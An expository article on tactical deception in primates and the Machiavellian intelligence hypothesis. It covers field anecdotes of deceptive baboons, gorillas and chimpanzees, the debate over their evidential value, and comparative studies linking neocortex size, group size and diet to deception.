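# Tactical deception in primates and the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

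## What tactical deception is and how it became evidence about intelligence

Tactical deception is the use of an ordinary act in an unusual context, so that another individual misreads it and the deceiver gains. Primatologists began to collect cases in the 1980s, mostly from monkeys and apes, because the cases seemed relevant to why primates are as intelligent as they are. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, competition and manipulation within social groups, including forming alliances, were a main reason this intelligence evolved.

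In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) describe an aggressive chase between two of the baboons they studied. The baboon being chased suddenly stood alert and scanned the horizon, as baboons do when they have spotted a predator or a neighbouring group. The observers could find nothing there. The pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

The fleeing baboon's behaviour does not show how much it understood, because it would look the same under three explanations. On a generous reading, the baboon knew that its pursuer would see it staring, conclude that something important was out there, and forget the chase. On a less generous one, it had learned that staring into the distance stops chases, but not why. It may even have believed it saw a leopard, in which case it deceived nobody.

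### The definition

Byrne and Whiten introduced the term in a 1985 paper on these baboons, to distinguish what they had seen from better-known kinds of animal deception. Their definition begins with "acts from the normal repertoire of an individual". Horizon-scanning qualifies, since every baboon does it, nearly always because there is something to look at. The deceptive use has to be rare compared with the honest one and occur in a different context; if baboons scanned empty horizons as often as full ones, the others would stop looking. The victim is "another familiar individual", which in practice means a member of the same group who knows the actor and will keep meeting it. Whiten and Byrne regard this as a severe constraint, because an animal that deceives the same individual too often will no longer be believed, and may also lose the help of others. The definition requires only that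 the victim be "likely to misinterpret what the acts signify", so a failed attempt still counts. The misinterpretation must work "to the advantage of the actor".

In tactical deception, an animal uses a behaviour from its repertoire to deceive when the situation calls for it, and can return that behaviour to its ordinary use afterwards. Camouflage and mimicry also mislead, but the disguise is permanent and the victims usually belong to another species. Some deceptive behaviour is just as fixed. In the most common reports of deception within a species, individuals of one sex routinely imitate the other.

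Functional deception is a wider category than tactical deception. It includes any behaviour that misleads others to the actor's benefit, even by accident and whatever the actor understands. Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, exclude accidents from tactical deception by requiring that the animal act in order to gain what the deception brings. For example, a low-ranking male macaque may stay at the edge of the group to avoid the dominant male, and so happen to mate where that male is unlikely to interfere. He benefits from being concealed, but this is not tactical deception because he did not go there to hide. This definition is stricter than the 1985 wording, which doesn't mention the actor's goals or any other mental state. It also requires more evidence, since an observer has to see the same individual use the trick repeatedly,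 and specifically when there is something to gain.

### What the baboon may have had in mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing and believing to others, and to predict their behaviour from them. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, after showing a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a person struggling with a problem and letting her pick the photograph that showed the solution. They thought the simplest explanation was that Sarah understood what the person was trying to do. They joked that an ape "could only be a mentalist" because it was not intelligent enough to be a behaviourist. Whiten and Byrne argue similarly about monkeys. Another animal's eyes, head and body move in so many combinations that a separate rule for each would be unwieldy, whereas "he is looking over there" covers them all. By their test,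 a monkey represents another's attention if it adjusts to the other's focus of attention and that focus is the only factor common to all those variations.

One of the easier parts of theory of mind is visual perspective taking, which means representing what another individual can or cannot see. Tracking a false belief, the classic test, is harder because it means distinguishing how things are from how another individual wrongly believes them to be. The pursuing baboon's false belief would be that there was something on the horizon.

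In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed counting such layers as orders of intentionality. An animal with wants and beliefs about the world is at the first order, and one with wants and beliefs about another's mental states is at the second. If the fleeing baboon wanted its pursuer to believe that the baboon had seen something, it was at the third order, because it had a want about a belief about a perception. Whiten and Byrne accordingly think that misdirecting others with one's gaze demands more than hiding does, because the deceiver has to represent the other's ability to use the deceiver's attention as a guide.

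The competing explanation is operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats acts that were rewarded before. The baboon might once have stopped fleeing because it really had spotted a predator, and found that its pursuer lost interest. A few such accidents would be enough to teach it the trick.

In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, Bennett (1988) explains why a successful trick does not show whether the deceiver thought about another animal's beliefs. Deception appealed to philosophers as evidence of such thought because an animal that acts in order to produce error or ignorance in another must have some representation of the other's state of mind. But the deceiver ultimately wants to change the other's behaviour. A baboon that tricks its pursuer wants the chase to stop, and it may or may not achieve this by thinking about what the pursuer believes.

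Overduin-de Vries and colleagues, adapting a scheme of Byrne and Whiten's, sort these possibilities into three levels. Learning by reward could explain level 1. Level 1.5 adds visual perspective taking, and level 2 adds an attempt to manipulate what the other knows or believes. For the baboon they would come out roughly like this:

| Level | What the baboon would have to grasp | What would count in favour |
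| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Staring into the distance ends chases | It does this repeatedly when chased, after earlier chases ended that way |
| 1.5 | The pursuer can see it staring | It stares only while the pursuer has a view of it |
| 2 | The pursuer will believe that something is out there | It avoids staring at places the pursuer already knows to be empty |

Whiten and Byrne give a fuller record of the same trick. An adolescent male attacked a juvenile, which screamed and ran after him. Several adults came over the hill giving aggressive grunts. When the male saw them coming, he stood up on his hind legs and stared across the valley. The adults stopped, looked that way too, and left him alone. The observers searched with binoculars and saw no predator and no other troop. If the male was tracking the adults' attention, he should have chosen a plausible direction, such as distant, complicated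 country rather than a nearby cliff face, and stopped staring if they turned their backs. Whiten and Byrne say their records of this kind are consistent with such adjustments but that none is conclusive.

The psychologist Roger Thomas did not accept even that. In *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, a commentary published alongside their article, he pointed out that the chased baboon might have seen something the observers missed, or mistaken a rock for a predator, or that the two animals might have been playing follow-the-leader. The observers' binoculars make it less likely that they missed a predator, but the baboon could still have been mistaken. A game seems a poor fit for the fuller record, which includes a screaming juvenile and a crowd of grunting adults. Still, Thomas's general complaint holds up, because a single incident may be a coincidence. Whiten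 and Byrne themselves wrote that no single observation could be definitive.

The chased baboon is therefore not good evidence for anything above level 1, and a strict reader may not accept even that. Byrne later took a similar view of tactical deception in general. In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018), he argues that animals could have learned most of the recorded deceptions from natural coincidences, provided they know a great deal about their companions and can pick up a new tactic in very few trials. He thinks a genetic explanation is improbable because only certain individuals deceive and the form of deception varies even within a species.

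### Where the hypothesis came from

Until the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved to deal with the physical world: getting at food, remembering safe places and noticing danger. Applied to human evolution, this view was called "Man the tool maker", and it treated complex society as a by-product of intelligence. But in 1953 Michael Chance and Allan Mead, impressed by the manoeuvring of male baboons, suggested that social challenges might select for intelligence in general. In 1966 Alison Jolly described lemurs that lived highly social lives yet seemed inept with objects. She proposed that intelligence might result from complex social life instead of producing it.

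*The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) contains the fullest early argument. Nicholas Humphrey, a Cambridge psychologist, began from the premise that natural selection removes surplus ability, so apes should not be much cleverer than they need to be. But apes that reason impressively in the laboratory seem to have little use for that ability in the forest. The gorillas he watched for two months did little except eat, sleep and play. Even chimpanzee technology needs less invention than one might think, since a chimpanzee can learn to fish for termites by copying an experienced one or trying sticks until something works. Humphrey therefore asked what in nature demands the reasoning that apes show in the laboratory.

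Humphrey argued that primates needed intelligence to deal with other members of their group. Each animal gains by keeping the group intact and also by outmanoeuvring the others in it. Because the others change their tactics in response to its own, it must look ahead through branching possibilities, as a chess player does. Its rivals belong to the same breeding population, so any heritable improvement in outwitting them will spread and raise the general standard. Humphrey called this a ratchet and expected it to continue until intelligence became a burden, most likely because social arguments took too long to resolve.

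The essay contains the phrase "plot and counter-plot" but no theory of deception. That theory came from separate work by Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who argued in 1978 that selection shapes animal signals to manipulate others. Earlier biologists had assumed that signals evolved to inform them. Whiten and Byrne combined the two lines of thought, arguing that animals benefit from reading minds in a society where behaviour can misrepresent intentions, so deception is a natural place to look for animals that do.

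The hypothesis predates the Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal's 1982 book *Chimpanzee Politics*, though popular accounts sometimes credit it to him. Humphrey had published six years earlier, and his postscript concedes that Jolly had anticipated him at several points. De Waal contributed the comparison with Machiavelli, whose remarks on power he found directly applicable to the alliances of chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo. Byrne and Whiten took up the name for their 1988 volume *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which reprinted the older theoretical papers together with new studies.

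The name has caused trouble ever since. The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, an essay defending Machiavelli, quotes the editors' 1988 preface, in which they expected criticism for seeming to stress "the nastier side of primate social behaviour". De Waal became uncomfortable with the label because it leaves out a chimpanzee who waits for the right moment to make up with a rival. Yet Whiten and Byrne (2009), in *Machiavellian intelligence*, a chapter written for the 1997 sequel, name "cunning co-operation" beside manipulation and deceit. Byrne's retrospective goes further and applies the hypothesis as much to friendship, reconciliation and mutual aid as to deception. Humphrey had already taken a broad view early on. He thought that the chief role of creative intellect was "to hold society together", and he faulted his own chess analogy because social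 animals, unlike chess players, temper their selfishness with sympathy.

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis allows for cooperation, but Byrne describes the ultimate benefits as selfish even though the means are sometimes altruistic. For example, a monkey grooms an unrelated companion and later gets support in a fight. This distinguishes the hypothesis from accounts based mainly on joint goals. The hypothesis also has little to do with "Machiavellianism" in personality psychology, a trait of unusually cold and manipulative people.

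### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate four claims: that social competition selected for intelligence, that deception is a measure of social intelligence, that deception requires theory of mind, and that theory of mind leads to deception.

The claim about selection could be true even if no primate had ever deceived another. Humphrey saw that it predicts that socially complex species should be more intelligent, and that one could easily explain away awkward cases such as the orangutan, which is clever but rather solitary. Byrne says nobody has settled whether social life has to be the main cause or only one of several. Some of the better evidence comes from Australian magpies and involves neither deception nor the usual comparisons of brain size. Magpies from larger groups do better on tests of learning, and the better learners reproduce more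 successfully. Byrne nonetheless gives up hope that the hypothesis could explain all the variation in animal intelligence.

Deception is also hard to use as a measure of intelligence. Deceptive acts are rare by definition, and they are rare partly because they stop benefiting the deceiver when they become common. The number recorded therefore depends on opportunity, benefit, and how closely people have been watching, as well as on ability. Whiten and Byrne raised all of these as rival explanations for why chimpanzees were recorded using so many more kinds of deception than gorillas.

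If level 1 deception exists, deception does not always require theory of mind. Some deceptions might, but researchers have become more cautious about attributing these to monkeys. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992), Byrne and Whiten associated the ability to attribute intentions with great apes, but thought the ability to work out what others see was as widespread among monkeys and apes as tactical deception. By 2015, Overduin-de Vries and colleagues judged that the evidence for deception in monkeys, as in fish, best fitted level 1, and reserved level 2 for apes and the crow family.

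An animal that knows behaviour depends on belief has a new way to change others' behaviour, so we would expect it to deceive them if it has a reason to and a fair chance of getting away with it. Byrne counts gorillas as typical great apes in what they can represent about others, yet Whiten and Byrne had very few reports of gorillas deceiving one another. One of their explanations was that gorillas living in a small, stable family group have little to gain by deceit and few chances to get away with it.

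## Byrne and Whiten's catalogue of deception in primates

Byrne and Whiten had seen the chased baboon and several similar incidents themselves, and they suspected that other primatologists had unreported examples. Deception ought to be subtle and rare among animals that know each other well, so anyone who studied one group would see only a few cases, which looked too anecdotal to publish. Chimpanzees were the exception, with published reports going back to the 1920s. Whiten and Byrne wondered whether chimpanzees were really special or just attracted scientists keen to find cleverness.

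Byrne and Whiten sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, most of them from the membership lists of the International Primatological Society. They gave their definition of tactical deception with some examples, and asked for records of anything that matched. Their 1988 article draws on 75 records, including a few they found in print. They included every submitted case except those of deception between species in captivity, even when they doubted that the act had a deceptive purpose or that anyone was fooled. Some records describe a few minutes of one animal's behaviour, while others summarise many sightings, such as a trick that Yukimaru Sugiyama saw Japanese macaques use more than 50 times in 27 years.

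### Who deceives whom, and how

Every record has an agent, the animal that deceives, and a target, the animal obstructing it. The dupe is the animal that is misled. This is usually the target, but sometimes the agent misleads a third animal and uses it against the target, which makes the dupe a tool as well. An agent may also divert the target towards a bystander, called the fall guy.

Whiten and Byrne sorted the records into five classes, with thirteen subclasses, according to what the deception achieves. One class, concealment, covers hiding from view, keeping quiet and avoiding looking at something desirable.

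Distraction draws the target's attention away from something. The anthropologist Shirley Strum described a female olive baboon who edged up to a male that had caught an antelope and did not like to share. She groomed him until he lolled back, then snatched the carcass and ran. She may not have planned this; perhaps she wanted the meat, couldn't get it, settled for grooming him and took the carcass when she had the chance. Whiten and Byrne would find a plan more likely if she had chosen a kind of grooming that makes a male lean back, such as under the chin, and had waited until he was sluggish.

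In the third class, creating an image, the agent makes itself look harmless or friendly. Dian Fossey, who studied wild gorillas, reported that a low-ranking female gazed at another gorilla's infant from the edge of the group, then turned away and began bending branches into a nest. She sat in it for a moment, moved a few feet closer and built another. After about forty minutes and six nests, she was sitting next to the dominant female and looking straight at the infant.

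Byrne and Whiten had themselves recorded manipulation through a social tool. A juvenile baboon approached an adult female who was feeding on a patch of loosened turf. She did not threaten it, but it screamed, and the group's only adult male came running. The female retreated and the juvenile fed in her place. This happened three times in about seven minutes, and on the third occasion the male chased the female for 20 metres and lunged as though to bite her. In all three of their records of this kind, the juvenile screamed only when potential helpers were nearby but out of sight, so they could not have seen that nobody had attacked it. The juvenile may have taken account of what the male knew, or it may have learned that screaming in full view of a male gets no result.

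Strum's meat-eating baboon is the example of deflection to a fall guy. When the same male killed again, he kept one hand on the antelope carcass while the female groomed him. She stopped grooming and chased his favourite female. He hesitated, then went to help his favourite, and the first female returned for the meat. Robert Mitchell, a psychologist who commented on the article, could see how animals in the last two classes manipulated one another but not how anyone was deceived. He has a point about the antelope case, because the favourite female really was under attack and the male was at most wrong about the reason. The screaming juvenile is a better case of deception, because the male in that case responded to an attack that had not happened.

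### Kummer's baboon behind a rock

Hamadryas baboons live in small units led by one adult male, who often does not tolerate a female grooming another male. Hans Kummer watched a female in a resting unit take 20 minutes to shift about two metres in a sitting position. She ended up behind a rock half a metre high, where she began to groom the unit's young male follower. Kummer was on a cliff slightly above them and could judge what the leader saw. The leader could see her tail, back and the crown of her head, but not her face, arms and front. The young male sat bent over and was completely hidden. The leader could therefore tell that she was there but probably not that she was grooming. Kummer doubted that this was an accident only because she had moved so slowly.

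On the mentalistic reading, which Whiten and Byrne favoured, the female represented what the leader could see from where he sat and positioned herself accordingly. They argued that she was not simply moving until she could no longer see him; she could have done that by turning round.

A simpler rule would be to groom young males behind rocks. The female could have learned it if leaders had attacked her for grooming them in the open and left her alone when something blocked the view. Punishment might also explain her slowness. John Baldwin, a sociologist who defended learning theory in his commentary, noted that animals often become slow and inhibited in situations where they have had a bad experience. The rule does not explain how neatly the rock hid the grooming from that particular leader. But this was one rock and one seating arrangement, and a rock that size could have blocked his view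 by chance.

Bennett raised a different difficulty. Even if the female did keep track of the leader's line of sight, she might have understood it in purely physical terms, as a matter of how close he was and whether anything stood between them. A predator likewise keeps downwind of its prey without thinking about the prey's mind.

To rule out the learned habit, an observer would have to see her do it again with the leader sitting elsewhere. If she was adjusting to his view, she should choose a different side of the rock and stop grooming when he stood up. Bennett's alternative is harder to exclude, because doing so requires a case in which the leader cannot see even though nothing blocks his line of sight. The psychologist Gordon Gallup suggested letting a baboon learn from experience what a blindfold does, then putting it near some prized food with a dominant male who was wearing one. A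 baboon that reasoned only about bodies and obstacles should be as cautious as it would be if the male had no blindfold.

### Fossey's gorilla beside the trail

Fossey's other record involves a gorilla she called S, whose group was moving slowly along a narrow trail in single file, with four animals behind her. S looked up into a tree and, according to Fossey, spotted an almost hidden clump of edible vine. Without looking at the gorillas behind her, she sat down beside the trail and groomed herself intently until they had all passed and were out of sight about 15 feet ahead. Then she climbed up quickly, broke off the vine, ate it hurriedly on the trail and ran to catch up.

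If S kept her eyes off the vine because the others might follow her gaze to it, she was treating them as able to work out what interested her. This would be third-order intentionality in Dennett's scheme, one order above what the mentalistic reading of Kummer's baboon requires. But S might only have learned not to go for good food while others were near enough to take it. The grooming can be explained without a separate purpose, since animals torn between two impulses often do something irrelevant, which ethologists call a displacement activity.

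The question is whether S avoided looking at the vine only when others could see where she was looking. Once they had passed and had their backs to her, she could have glanced up safely even while they were still in sight. A gorilla that understood this might have done so, whereas one that was simply waiting to be alone would have had no reason to treat that moment differently. Fossey did not record where S was looking then. Whiten and Byrne thought it suggestive that S held back only when others were present, but accepted that she might have been responding to their presence and not to their attention. They had similar reports of chimpanzees avoiding looking at food, including several from Emil Menzel's experiments.

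### Can anecdotes be evidence?

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 26 commentaries with the article, followed by a reply. Most of the fieldworkers supported the project. The objections came largely from psychologists, and many concerned how the authors had obtained the records.

Irwin Bernstein, a psychologist who studied primates, compared Byrne and Whiten's collection of anecdotes to asking people to report any dream that came before an accident to the person they had dreamt about. Many people would reply, but their reports would be worthless without some idea of how often such dreams occur by chance. Gordon Burghardt quoted an older version of the complaint from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who wrote that hundreds of dogs get lost and nobody writes about them, but one that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes a famous anecdote.

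Whiten and Byrne had anticipated this problem. They wrote that the gorilla who built six nests might always build about six, and that the baboon might groom that male nearly all the time. They proposed measuring how often an animal performs the act when it has nothing to gain. If the baboon normally grooms that male's chin in only one minute out of a thousand, the chance of her doing so by coincidence at the right moment is one in a thousand. That calculation works only for a moment chosen in advance. Over several thousand such moments, a one-in-a-thousand coincidence will turn up a few times, and those are the cases observers will report in a questionnaire.

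Byrne and Whiten also looked for the same trick in reports from independent observers. This helps to exclude a fluke or one person's mistake, but it's less useful if the observers favour the same kind of story. Bernstein cited the precedent of W. Lauder Lindsay, who in 1880 had also gathered reports from people he considered reliable, searched them for repeated patterns, and concluded that animals commit suicide and engage in crime. On the other side of the debate, Burghardt noted that infanticide among primates went unrecognised for years because it is so rarely seen, yet it turned out to matter a great deal.

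Thomas was more concerned about the inferences observers put into their descriptions. In one chimpanzee record, from de Waal, a male called Dandy was courting a female when an older male came round the corner, and Dandy immediately dropped his hands over his erection. De Waal had already described the pair as courting "surreptitiously" and Dandy as looking round to see whether other males were watching. Thomas asked how the next act could then look like anything but deception. He also removed the inferences from a record by the biologist Stuart Altmann, in which female baboons "pretend" to be interested in grooming a mother when they really want to touch her infant. In Thomas's version, a female grooms a mother and then touches the infant.

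Whiten and Byrne replied that nobody can be sure of having noticed everything relevant, whether in an experiment or in the field, and that Thomas broke his own rule when he suggested that the baboons were playing follow-the-leader. But Thomas's rewriting does show that Altmann's record is not good evidence of deception, and Altmann himself had doubted that experienced mothers were fooled. Kummer's record holds up much better when rewritten in the same way, because most of it describes distances, postures and what was visible from where.

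Both gorilla records came from Fossey, and Humphrey did not trust her as a witness. He had known her in the field and thought she identified so closely with gorillas that she saw human qualities everywhere. He asked how she could know that S had "spied" the vine, except from what S did later. He had also watched Fossey build fake nests to get close to gorillas, the same trick she attributed to one of them. Whiten and Byrne answered that S had stayed near the vine and gone straight to it once the others left, which is reasonable evidence that she had seen it. They also said that Fossey might have learned the nest trick from a gorilla. That is possible, but the nest record needs a second observer.

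Missing context could also make a good record look weak. Frans Plooij had seen a chimpanzee at Gombe, in Tanzania, about to take bananas from a metal box that staff had just opened by remote control. A second chimpanzee appeared, and the first closed the box, walked off a few metres and sat down as if nothing had happened. The newcomer left, hid behind a tree and watched. When the first chimpanzee opened the box again, the other came back, displaced him and ate the bananas. Bernstein asked why a dominant animal would hide and watch when it could simply have opened the box itself. Plooij explained to Whiten and Byrne that the staff did not open boxes when two chimpanzees were present, so the second could not have found out whether there was food by driving the first away.

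### The animal's past

Almost none of the records included the deceiver's history. Whiten and Byrne had asked for any evidence of how the behaviour originated, but even their most diligent contributors had almost none. Baldwin thought this was the central weakness. He argued that an animal that learns a trick from a lucky accident may use it again in similar situations and refine it with practice. Because this can begin in infant play, an adult could have quite elaborate skills. He complained that Whiten and Byrne had not seriously tested any of this against their records. They replied that they had assumed learning by default and had claimed more than that in only a few cases.

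Whiten and Byrne were wary of laboratory experiments because these usually involve long training, which makes it hard to tell whether an animal understands why a trick works. Cecilia Heyes, an experimental psychologist, answered that wild animals may have had just as much training that nobody documented. She wanted researchers first to identify behaviour that looks intentional, whatever its history, and then to find out what produces it. Finding that conditioning produced it would be valuable, she argued, because people tend to assume that flexible behaviour must have a special mental cause. Whiten and Byrne agreed that an animal might learn a trick by trial and error and come to understand it later, but they still preferred natural settings because conditioning experiments teach if-then rules. This hardly answers Heyes, since a baboon that has dealt with the same bullies for years has had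 plenty of opportunity to learn such rules too.

Dennett pointed out that repetition makes the problem worse, because a trick that works once may be luck, but one that an animal uses over and over looks like habit. If the victims never catch on, fooling them was not hard, and if they do, a clever deceiver will stop. Dennett concluded that the sign of intelligence is changing tactics in response to the victim's countermeasures, which nobody can see in a single incident. Strum suggested following one animal all day, every day, for at least three months, and had already tried it for one month. Whiten and Byrne called this one of the most exciting ideas to come out of the exchange, though they recognised how much work it would take.

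### The larger collection and the comparison of species

In their reply they invited new records and included a list of ten questions. Contributors had to say how they knew that an animal was deceived, whether it had used the tactic before, whether it could have learned it from a coincidence, and roughly how many hours they had spent observing the species. Byrne and Whiten also loosened their definition. The victim no longer had to be a familiar individual. Deceptive acts no longer had to be rare either, because Mitchell had pointed out that false alarms can be common when ignoring a true one might be fatal. The enlarged collection, published in 1990, took up 101 pages of the journal *Primate Report*.

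A larger collection mattered especially for comparing species, because in the 1988 article the numbers of people consulted had been very uneven:

| Group | Primatologists sent the questionnaire | Kinds of deception reported, out of 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baboons, macaques and their relatives | 59 | 13 |
| Chimpanzees | 12 | 9 |
| Gorillas | 10 | 2 |
| Lemurs and other prosimians | 7 | 0 |
| Marmosets and tamarins | 7 | 0 |
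| Colobus monkeys and their relatives | 6 | 0 |
| Gibbons | 5 | 0 |
| Howler monkeys, sakis and their relatives | 3 | 2 |
| Orangutans | 2 | 0 |

The psychologist Peter Smith noticed that the groups with more specialists tended to have more kinds of deception. The number of specialists could account for much of the monkeys' lead, but not for the gap between chimpanzees and gorillas. These two had similar numbers of specialists, but there were 33 records for chimpanzees and two for gorillas. But the chimpanzees were all either captive or fed by researchers, who could watch them unusually closely. Strum thought that these conditions also made chimpanzee society more like baboon society, and so gave them more occasion to deceive.

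De Waal disagreed. After six years of studying chimpanzees, he had moved to rhesus monkeys, looked just as hard for deception and found little, all of it simple. The comparison is useful because the same person observed both species. Whiten and Byrne nevertheless wondered whether people tend to see more intelligence in the species whose signals they know best.

For the 1992 comparison, Byrne and Whiten adjusted the figures for how much researchers had studied each group. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* they reported that baboons, and especially chimpanzees, still had disproportionately many records of deception, while lemurs and their relatives had none. The adjustment makes it unlikely that chimpanzees ranked highest merely because more people had studied them. However, it may not account for differences in the quality of the observations, since an hour beside a feeding station may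 reveal more than an hour in thick forest.

Chimpanzees also stood out in the records that implied an understanding of others' intentions, which Byrne and Whiten associated with great apes in general. They attributed the evolution of such differences between species less to any particular kind of society than to life on the savannah and a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. They linked this larger neocortex to larger bodies.

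## Brain size and deception across primate species

Twelve years after that comparison, Byrne and his research assistant Nadia Corp tested whether primates with a larger neocortex deceive more. Deception suited such a test because the field records covered every main branch of the primates, whereas psychologists had tested most other mental abilities in only a few species. In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), they compared each species' rate of deception with measurements of its brain. They included 18 species, according to the science writer Carl Zimmer's *Machiavellian Monkeys* (2004). Once they allowed for how much observers had studied each species, the volume of the neocortex predicted the rate of deception well. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect.

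Large animals tend to have more of every part of the brain, so if deception merely increased with body size, parts other than the neocortex should have predicted it about as well as the neocortex did.

The result for group size is weak evidence against the idea that animals in large groups deceive more because they have more companions to deceive. With 18 species, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so group size could account for a fifth of the variation in deception without the correlation being significant.

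### Allowing for observer effort

Correcting for how much researchers have studied each species can reverse which of two species ranks higher for deception. Suppose observers have recorded 12 deceptions in species A, which has 60 published papers, and 6 in species B, which has 10. Species A has 0.2 records per paper and species B has 0.6, so B ranks higher after the correction, although it has half as many records.

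Dividing like this assumes that twice as much study produces twice as many records. It also gives any species with no records a rate of zero, which means very little if there are only five papers on that species. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) instead included the number of papers as a predictor in their regression and estimated its effect from the data. They analysed 24 species, using mostly the same records, and found that deception was associated with cooperation but not significantly with neocortex size. The correlation Byrne and Corp found may therefore depend on which other species characteristics the analysis includes.

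Both pairs of researchers accepted any record that the original observer considered deceptive, so Thomas's complaint that observers put inferences into their descriptions also applies to the totals. If observers read more cunning into the behaviour of large-brained species, that alone could produce a correlation, and correcting for how much each species had been studied would not remove it.

### Why related species are not separate evidence

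Closely related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same features. Two species of baboon may both have a large neocortex and a tendency to deceive because their common ancestor had both, in which case the combination evolved only once. This is a serious problem here because lemurs and their relatives have a small neocortex and, in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, no records of deception at all. Some invented figures show what can go wrong:

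| Species | Neocortex volume (cm³) | Deception rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lemur A | 5 | 0 |
| Lemur B | 6 | 0 |
| Baboon A | 80 | 3 |
| Baboon B | 90 | 2 |

Deception rises steeply with neocortex volume across the four species, but only because baboons have more neocortex and deceive more than lemurs. The lemur with more neocortex deceives no more than the other lemur, and the baboon with more neocortex deceives less than the other baboon. The difference between lemurs and baboons may go back to a single ancient split and could have many possible causes.

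Phylogenetic regression is the usual remedy. An ordinary regression fits a line such as

deception rate = a + b × neocortex size + e

where e is the amount by which a species departs from the line. It assumes that one species' departure tells us nothing about another's. Phylogenetic regression uses a dated family tree, and in its standard form it expects the departures of two species to correlate in proportion to the history they share. If the tree goes back 70 million years and two species separated 7 million years ago, they share nine-tenths of that history and the expected correlation is 0.9. For a lemur and a baboon, which separated near the root, it is close to zero. What two close relatives have in common then counts for little more than it would in one species, while the differences between them count for more. Many researchers also estimate a number called lambda, which scales all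 these correlations down if relatedness turns out to matter less. If lambda is zero, the result is an ordinary regression.

In *Primate encephalization*, Lefebvre (2012) reviewed only studies that controlled for ancestry, including Byrne and Corp's, so the split between lemurs and monkeys is unlikely to explain their whole result. Lefebvre adds that deception was associated with both the absolute and relative size of the neocortex.

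### Group size or diet

Byrne and Corp considered their result consistent with the idea that social challenges had enlarged the neocortex. The best-known evidence for that idea is a correlation that the British psychologist Robin Dunbar published in 1992. Across 38 primate genera, those with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain tended to live in larger groups. According to Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which covers cooperation as well as deceit, primates in larger groups need more neocortex to keep track of more relationships, alliances and conflicts.

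The main rival explanation is diet. Fruit is harder to keep track of than leaves because it grows in scattered places and ripens at different times, and it also helps supply the energy that a large brain uses. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues analysed 144 species and found that diet predicted brain size but sociality did not, a result that Lab Manager's *Why Are Primates Big-Brained?* presented as a challenge to the social brain hypothesis. In the same year, Lauren Powell and colleagues analysed 99 species and found that brain size was associated with diet, home range and whether a species is active by day or night, but not with group size.

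Both teams measured brain size by the volume of the skull cavity. This allows large samples, because researchers can measure skulls in museums, but it does not show how much of the brain is neocortex. Dunbar had used the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Byrne and Corp concentrated on the volume of the neocortex itself. Other researchers use relative brain size, which is how much larger a species' brain is than expected for its body weight.

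These measures can give different results for the same animals. Deaner and colleagues (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, scaled the neocortex in three ways. With one, group size was a better predictor than home range. With the other two, either could be the better predictor, depending on choices such as whether to include outliers. Lefebvre describes a 2006 study by Walker and colleagues in which only home range predicted relative brain size and only group size predicted the neocortex ratio.

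Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, set out to see how often this happens. They took 40 species and six possible predictors of brain size, and ran a regression for every combination of predictors, always including body weight. That gave 63 regressions for the whole brain and another 63 for the neocortex, with each predictor appearing in 32 of each. The table gives the number of those 32 in which some of the predictors were significant:

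| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of females in the group | 4 | 32 |
| Fruit in the diet | 26 | 0 |
| Lifespan | 26 | 6 |
| Age at which females mature | 2 | 11 |
| Innovation | 0 | 0 |

They concluded that the evidence does not justify singling out any of the explanations they examined. But the results in their table are more consistent than their title suggests. Fruit in the diet usually predicts the size of the whole brain, and the number of females always predicts the size of the neocortex. All 32 regressions use the same 40 species, so they are not independent confirmations, but they do show that the link between group size and the neocortex holds when the other predictors change.

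Wartel and colleagues also repeated earlier analyses with different data. When they combined DeCasien's figures on diet and other characteristics with figures from other sources, eating fruit no longer had a significant effect on brain size. When they kept DeCasien's predictors but replaced the skull volumes with measurements of actual brains, the effect of group size became significant.

More data also weakened Dunbar's prediction, based on his correlation, that humans naturally live in groups of about 150. The predicted size fell to 22, with a 95% range from far less than one person to more than 300 million. The correlation is therefore useless for predicting the group size of a single species, but it may still be a real trend, because individual species can scatter very widely around a trend.

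### The replies from the social-brain side

Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, argued that the two sides had been measuring different things. They sorted 44 published analyses by brain measure. Social measures were associated with the neocortex ratio in all six studies that tested this, but with relative brain size in only 7 of 15. By contrast, leaf-eating species had small brains for their bodies in six of seven studies, while ecological measures were related to the neocortex ratio in only one of five. They interpreted relative brain size as reflecting how large a brain a species can support, and the neocortex as reflecting what the species can do with that brain.

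This agrees well with the pattern in Wartel's table. However, most studies of primate brains have relied on one classic set of measurements, so six studies out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds. Shultz and Dunbar warn that some studies share data and that researchers may not have reported negative results.

They also object to the practice of controlling for body weight, which they think changes the question from how much a brain can process to whether it is unusually large for the animal. Their own index of complex behaviour, which includes deception, correlated with overall brain size, but the association disappeared when they added body weight to the regression. Losing the association is a serious problem if a large animal needs more brain merely to run its body, but not if thinking depends on the total amount of neocortex, whatever the size of the animal.

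Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, tries to fit diet into the social explanation. He argues that predators push some species towards larger bodies and others towards larger groups. Larger groups require larger brains, which a species can support only by eating more fruit. He bases this on comparisons between 31 pairs of related primates, using life on the ground as a sign of danger from predators. If he is right, fruit-eating would correlate with brain size because large brains need this food, while group size would explain why large brains evolved. This is plausible, but it relies on correlations among living species, which could also arise if a richer diet had allowed brains to grow first.

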